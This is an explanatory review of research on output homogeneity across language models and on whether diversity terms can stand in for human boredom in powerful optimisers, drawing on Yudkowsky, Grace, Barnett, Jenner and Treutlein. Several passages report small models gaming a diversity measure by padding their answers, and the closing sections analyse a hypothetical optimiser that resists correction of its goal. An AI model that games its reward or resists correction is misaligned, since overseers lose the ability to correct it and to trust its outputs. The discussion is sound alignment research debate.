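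Other preferences appear after pretraining. The base version of OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, never produced "serendipity" in 199 answers to "Pick a word". After supervised fine-tuning, it produced the word 14% of the time, although only 395 of about 2.15 million training examples contained it.

Reward models may make different models' outputs more alike if they favour one of several answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item, and found that reward models agreed less with people on answers of similar quality. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because removing the clearly good and bad answers leaves less variation in quality, which would lower the correlation even if a reward model's errors were equally small on all answers.

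### Whether newer models are more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared models released over three years, using the 100 Hivemind prompts and a standard creativity test of listing unusual uses for everyday objects. Diversity, measured by embeddings, fell significantly over time, though they call the analysis preliminary.

Parikh found a less uniform pattern. He measured surprisal, which is how unlikely a model's answers are among those of all the other models. Each extra bit halves that likelihood. Surprisal fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen also became more conventional. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00, but several later Claude models scored higher, including Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. The overall trend was no longer statistically significant when he compared small models with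 small ones and large with large.

Reasoning before answering also made models more conventional. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with default reasoning settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning. A developer can therefore make a model more like other models by turning reasoning on, without changing its training.

### When people write with a model

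In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Readers rated stories from the five-idea group about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. But stories in both GPT-4 groups were more similar to one another than stories by people working alone.

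Offering each writer more ideas may not make the group's ideas more varied. Suppose a model has ten ideas and shows each writer five at random, and the writer picks one of them at random. Two writers will choose the same idea 10% of the time, the same rate as if each saw only one random idea. The overlap falls only if the system keeps track of the ideas it has given to others, which would let it give ten writers ten different ideas.

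*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with another creativity aid in a study of 36 people. Different users' ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, even though each user produced more ideas and described them in more detail. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to polish people's writing largely kept its content but made its style more uniform.

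*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) comes closer to testing whether more varied suggestions preserve variety across users. People wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with a version trained on human feedback. Only the version trained on feedback made different people's essays significantly more alike, mainly because the text it contributed was less varied. This suggests that more varied suggestions could preserve variety across users, but the two models differed in other ways, and neither was trained with an explicit diversity objective.

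AI suggestions can make a group's ideas more varied. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT, from earlier participants, or from both. When groups saw many AI ideas, their own ideas became more varied overall, but individual ideas were no more creative. In that experiment, AI ideas were added to a pool of human ones, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers received no ideas from other people. That difference may explain the opposite results, but neither experiment tested it.

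*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* points out a limit of controlled experiments that give every participant the same task. These experiments show what happens to people who follow instructions. Outside an experiment, people bring different tasks to a model, which adds variety that the experiments remove.

### An objective that looks beyond one model

To act on between-model homogeneity, an objective needs information from outside the model. One option is to reward answers that other models rarely give:

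γ · E[ −log q(y) ]

Here q(y) is the share of other models' answers that match y, and γ is a weight. This is close to Parikh's surprisal, which he uses only to measure finished models. If 95% of other models' answers are "oak", that answer has a surprisal of 0.07 bits, while a tree named in 1% of answers has a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

The most unusual model in the census, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers appeared in no other model's output. In a sample of 22 of these answers, 15 were valid, but most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. A reward for rarity would therefore need a check on quality, like the one in DIVER's bonus.

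Rarity alone would also make a model repeat itself. Each answer has a fixed score, so the best policy always gives the rarest valid one. Adding an entropy bonus with weight η prevents this. If all valid answers earn the same reward and there is no KL penalty, the target distribution is

π*(y) ∝ q(y)^( −γ/η )

The result then depends on what other developers do. Suppose every model outputs "oak" 95% of the time and each of five other trees 1% of the time. All the developers then train their next models against the current ones, using the same weights. The table shows how often the models would output "oak".

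| Release | γ equal to η | γ half of η |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 95% |
| First | 0.2% | 2% |
| Second | 95% | 38% |
| Third | 0.2% | 10% |

With equal weights, the models abandon oak together and then return to it together, as an image generator can alternate between two faces. With the smaller weight on rarity, they settle towards an even split among the six trees. But all the models have the same list, so the rarity term has increased variety within each model without making the models differ from one another. To make them differ, developers would have to train the models one after another or divide the possible answers among them.

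Sarkar and colleagues tried the sequential approach in the cooperative game Overcooked, training each new team to be incompatible with earlier teams. They had to add mixed-play to discourage sabotage. The diversity rewards for language models described earlier compare a model's answers only with one another, not with other models' answers. Jiang and colleagues list diversity-aware training objectives as future work.

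Human text is a more stable comparison because it does not change each time another developer releases a model. Skobelev and colleagues' fine-tuning on survey answers is a small example of using it. If two models matched the human distribution exactly, their answers would coincide as often as those of two people. For the trees in Parikh's census, that would be far less often than now. The models would still share one distribution, including any answers that people often repeat. In Parikh's human data, 66% of the American students named the United States when asked for a country, while the models spread their answers over several other countries.

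This approach also needs human answers free of model-written text. Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot was unusable, which suggests that such answers are already hard to collect from paid volunteers online.

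## Would a diversity term replace human boredom in a powerful optimiser?

Every diversity term described so far needs somebody to decide in advance which differences count. People avoid repetition without any such specification because they get bored. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a very powerful AI system would lack this check unless its goals included it. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but no boredom, and that controls everything within its reach. It would spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again".

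Yudkowsky had described boredom in more detail eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom*. People do not want to tire of breathing, although they repeat the same movement for decades, and they do not want to tire of thinking either. They do tire of playing one level of a video game, and slightly changing the colour of the pixels each time would not help. He suggests that people want novelty at a level between breathing, which is too simple to vary, and thinking, which is general enough to allow endless different thoughts. At that level, an activity is novel if people can still learn something from it.

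### Exploration stops when it no longer pays

Yudkowsky argues that the need to explore would not by itself give an intelligent agent something like boredom. An efficient agent, in his view, explores only while new information is worth the effort of getting it, and then repeats the best option it has found.

A choice between two slot machines shows why. Machine A pays 60 cents on every play. Machine B also pays a fixed amount, but the gambler does not know how much. There is a 20% chance that it pays $1 and an 80% chance that it pays 30 cents, and one try will settle the matter. Over N plays, trying B once and then staying with the better machine changes the expected winnings, compared with always playing A, by

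0.2 · 0.40 · N − 0.8 · 0.30 = 0.08 · N − 0.24 dollars

The first part is the gain if B is better, and the second is the loss on a single play if it is not. Trying B raises the gambler's average winnings if more than three plays are left. With 1,000 plays left, trying B once adds $79.76 on average, and the gambler then uses one machine for the other 999.

The standard version of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, which *Exploration-Exploitation problems* describes as a bank of slot machines with variable payoffs and a limited number of attempts. When payouts are random, the gambler needs more tries, but each one tends to add less information than the last. If payouts drift over time, it helps to recheck the other machines occasionally. In either case, playing more than one machine adds nothing to the winnings by itself.

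This follows by deduction for any agent that cares only about the total. Yudkowsky extends it to an imagined AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system would put a lot of effort into research at first and less as the discoveries became smaller, and it would always make paperclips by the best method it knew. Its research might stay varied for a very long time, since spreading through a galaxy poses many problems, while its paperclips were all alike. Applying this to real AI systems requires a separate assumption that they would pursue a single total in this way. Yudkowsky's claim is about the "vast majority" of possible maximisers, which does not establish what kind of system training would produce.

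Human boredom may have begun as a similar calculation. Geana, Wilson and colleagues suggest in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* that feelings such as curiosity and boredom may signal the value of information. Yudkowsky also thinks that evolution may have produced boredom to make people explore. But people now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception, and would want to hear other songs even if they were certain they had found the best one.

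### Dividing a million places

A diversity term makes variety part of what the agent is trying to maximise, so the agent still has a reason to produce varied outputs when it has nothing left to learn.

Suppose an optimiser has to fill a million places in a library with stories. Type i has a value of vᵢ for a single story, and nᵢ stories of that type contribute

vᵢ · √nᵢ

to the total. The square root makes repetition less valuable, so 100 stories of one type count only ten times as much as one. One more story of type i adds about vᵢ / (2√nᵢ). In the best division, this amount is the same for every type, because otherwise moving a place from one type to another would raise the total. The number of places for each type is therefore proportional to vᵢ².

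With two types worth 1.0 and 0.9, the places are split in the ratio 1 to 0.81, so the better type gets 552,486 and the other gets 447,514. The total is about 1,345, compared with 1,000 for a library of only the better type. A more powerful optimiser would come closer to this split, so stronger optimisation would not remove the variety. Under the exponential target derived earlier, a reward gap of 0.1 could leave the lesser type with almost no places.

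The result depends on how quickly repetition loses value. If the contribution is vᵢ · nᵢᵖ, with p between 0 and 1, the number of places, nᵢ, is proportional to vᵢ^(1/(1 − p)).

| Power p | Places for the type worth 1.0 | Places for the type worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 552,486 | 447,514 |
| 0.9 | 741,467 | 258,533 |
| 0.99 | 999,973 | 27 |
| 1 (no diversity term) | 1,000,000 | 0 |

A power of 0.99 still formally rewards variety, but a reader who picked stories at random would hardly ever meet the second type.

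The square root can also reward too much variety. Suppose one type is worth 1.0 and 10,000 others are worth 0.1 each. Each poor type gets only a hundredth as many places as the good one, but together they fill 99% of the library. *In Praise of Boredom* imagines aliens with this problem, who tire of things so quickly that they never play a game long enough to become good at it.

### A serial number as a new type

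The calculation assumed that somebody had already sorted the stories into types. Now suppose that the measure treats any difference in the text as a new type, and the optimiser can print a different serial number on each story. Every type then has one member, and since the square root of 1 is 1, the total is the sum of the stories' values.

The best library therefore contains a million copies of the story worth 1.0, each with its own number, and scores 1,000,000. The earlier mixture of two types, with serial numbers added, would score only 955,249. The diversity term is still in the formula and every story counts as unique, but the optimiser is again repeating its best option. This is also a deduction. It assumes only that the measure counts a trivial difference and that the optimiser can produce that difference without making the story worth less, and it assumes nothing about consciousness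 or the far future.

Yudkowsky describes the same possibility with his video game example. Aliens who counted fewer things as the same than humans do could stay entertained by new pixel shades, and to people their civilisation would seem to do one thing for ever.

A better measure, such as embedding distance, would usually give little credit for near-copies. The optimiser would then have to look for an easy change that the measure counted as large. Small trained models have already found such changes. One added irrelevant puzzles after its correct answers. These experiments are direct evidence that models can exploit a diversity measure in this way, but applying them to a system powerful enough to shape the future is an argument by analogy.

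Yudkowsky's account of novelty suggests a different measure, which would reward an output for what it teaches. This would exclude the serial numbers, because anyone who has seen a few can predict the rest, but it would still reward a million pages from a telephone directory, since each contains facts the reader did not know. Yudkowsky writes of new "insights", which telephone numbers would hardly provide, but a training program that rewarded insights would need a definition of one. He also doubts that human boredom works exactly as he describes.

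People disagree about repetition. Carlsmith writes in *An even deeper atheism* that a decent number of people, including several of his friends, would accept a future in which the best experiences repeat indefinitely. They might change their minds after more thought, but he points out that nobody has shown that people's values would converge this way. A diversity term that copied one group's boredom could therefore give another group more or less variety than it wanted.

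### Learning the measure from people

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies to Yudkowsky's essay that nobody has to define variety by hand if a system can learn it from examples. She accepts that removing boredom completely could ruin a future, but doubts that training on human data produces errors of that kind. Human faces would be "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, and Grace thinks a person listing human values from memory could forget boredom in the same way.

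Trained systems provide some support for her view. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on survey answers without a diversity term, and with enough answers the models became about as varied as people. A system that only imitates people can copy the results of their boredom.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and could output its judgements in a form that other programs can use. A developer could therefore use a language model to check whether two stories differ in a way that people would care about. The model would not count the serial numbers as such a difference. Jain and colleagues' experiment also supports the idea, since language models given a suitable definition of difference agreed closely with human raters, though less closely on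 creative writing.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting human judgements. He saw the difficulty as making the system prefer what people prefer. Barnett replied that he had not claimed otherwise, and that his point was about having an explicit, usable function for human values.

If Barnett's claim is correct, a developer could write a much better diversity term, but it would still be unclear what a model trained on that term would learn. One model might learn to produce stories that people find different, while another might learn only which differences the judge accepts. The two could earn identical rewards throughout training and behave differently afterwards. Another commenter questioned how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. Nobody in the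 exchange offered a test that would settle this.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), Jenner and Treutlein question the comparison with faces. They argue that a generator draws new faces from a learned distribution and does not search for an extreme. If a program instead searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result does not look like a face. Reinforcement learning with a learned diversity judge is closer to this kind of search, because it changes the policy in whatever way raises the judge's score.

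They agree with Grace that some errors are harmless. Let U be the true value of an output and U′ the learned score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the optimiser picks the output y with the highest learned score, and y* is the best by the true value, then

U(y) ≥ U′(y) − ε ≥ U′(y*) − ε ≥ U(y*) − 2ε

If a score's error is at most ε for every possible output, the output with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Tests on ordinary examples can only show that the error is small for most outputs. The scores that concern Jenner and Treutlein are accurate in familiar cases and badly wrong in a few others.

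Carlsmith discusses the general form of this worry, known as extremal Goodhart. Two measures can agree over the ordinary range but be unrelated at the extremes, so the highest score on one is no guide to the other. He warns that the argument isn't airtight, because someone still has to show when and why the agreement breaks down. In the library, the reason is clear, since a serial number is trivial to add and earns full credit on the crude measure. For a judge trained on human ratings, there is no such general proof, only evidence from particular errors that models have found.

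### Optimisation that stops short of the extreme

Those errors matter only if the system finds them. Suppose a learned judge is right about nearly all stories, but one in 100,000 contains a trick of phrasing that makes an old plot score as completely new. A system that writes 16 stories and keeps the highest-scoring one will produce such a story about 0.016% of the time, while one that chooses among a million will produce one 99.995% of the time. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so limiting the search protects against its errors.

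Grace doubts that useful AI systems have to search so hard. No physical system can fully maximise anything, because the calculations would be too large. She imagines a household machine that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as which way to move in the hallway. It could tidy reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it. She expects businesses to prefer systems like this if stronger optimisers keep producing costly surprises.

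Jenner and Treutlein reply that this works for familiar tasks, such as driving. But people also want things that nobody yet knows how to achieve, and a system that achieved them would have to find new methods. Competition can make even ordinary goals harder. If one political party uses a capable AI system to place advertisements, its opponent needs a better one. Requests for variety also differ in how much search they need. A model can suggest five plots for a children's story with very little search, but a thousand new approaches to an unsolved scientific problem would require much more.

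The experiments with trained systems do not clearly favour either side. Even small models learned to pad their answers, so a system can exploit a faulty measure without extreme optimisation, but the padding mostly just wasted readers' time. No experiment has produced anything like a future filled with one repeated experience. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires both a faulty measure and a system with nearly complete control, and the training experiments provide evidence only about the measure.

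### Changing the measure later

A faulty measure may do little lasting harm if people can replace it. Researchers have replaced faulty measures several times, as Chen and colleagues did after they saw the padding. Boredom helps people detect these faults, because a reader can notice that a collection is tedious before anyone has defined what is wrong with it.

People still have to check the outputs, which is harder when there are a million of them and the diversity score is high. Jenner and Treutlein also describe two ways in which gradual correction could fail. People might not notice a slow decline, or a method might work well until systems reach a certain level of ability and then fail too suddenly for anyone to repair it. For variety, an unnoticed decline seems more likely, because a user who receives one pleasant story has no reason to complain, and only a comparison across many users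 would show that they all received the same one.

A powerful optimiser might also resist the change. Suppose the library's optimiser uses the serial-number measure and can predict that, if people corrected it, it would divide the places between the two types of story. By its present measure, that library would be worth at most 955,249, while the existing one is worth 1,000,000. An agent that judged every decision by its present measure would therefore count the correction as a loss and have a reason to prevent it. This conclusion follows from strong assumptions. The agent has to plan ahead, understand that people may change its goal, and care about what happens after they do. Grace points out that a system with short-term goals would have much less reason to act this way.

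*Value is Fragile* is about the case where such resistance succeeds. Yudkowsky argues that if no agent with any power still valued novelty, nothing would bring it back. In the diversity experiments, by contrast, the researchers could read the outputs, stop the run and train the models again with another measure.
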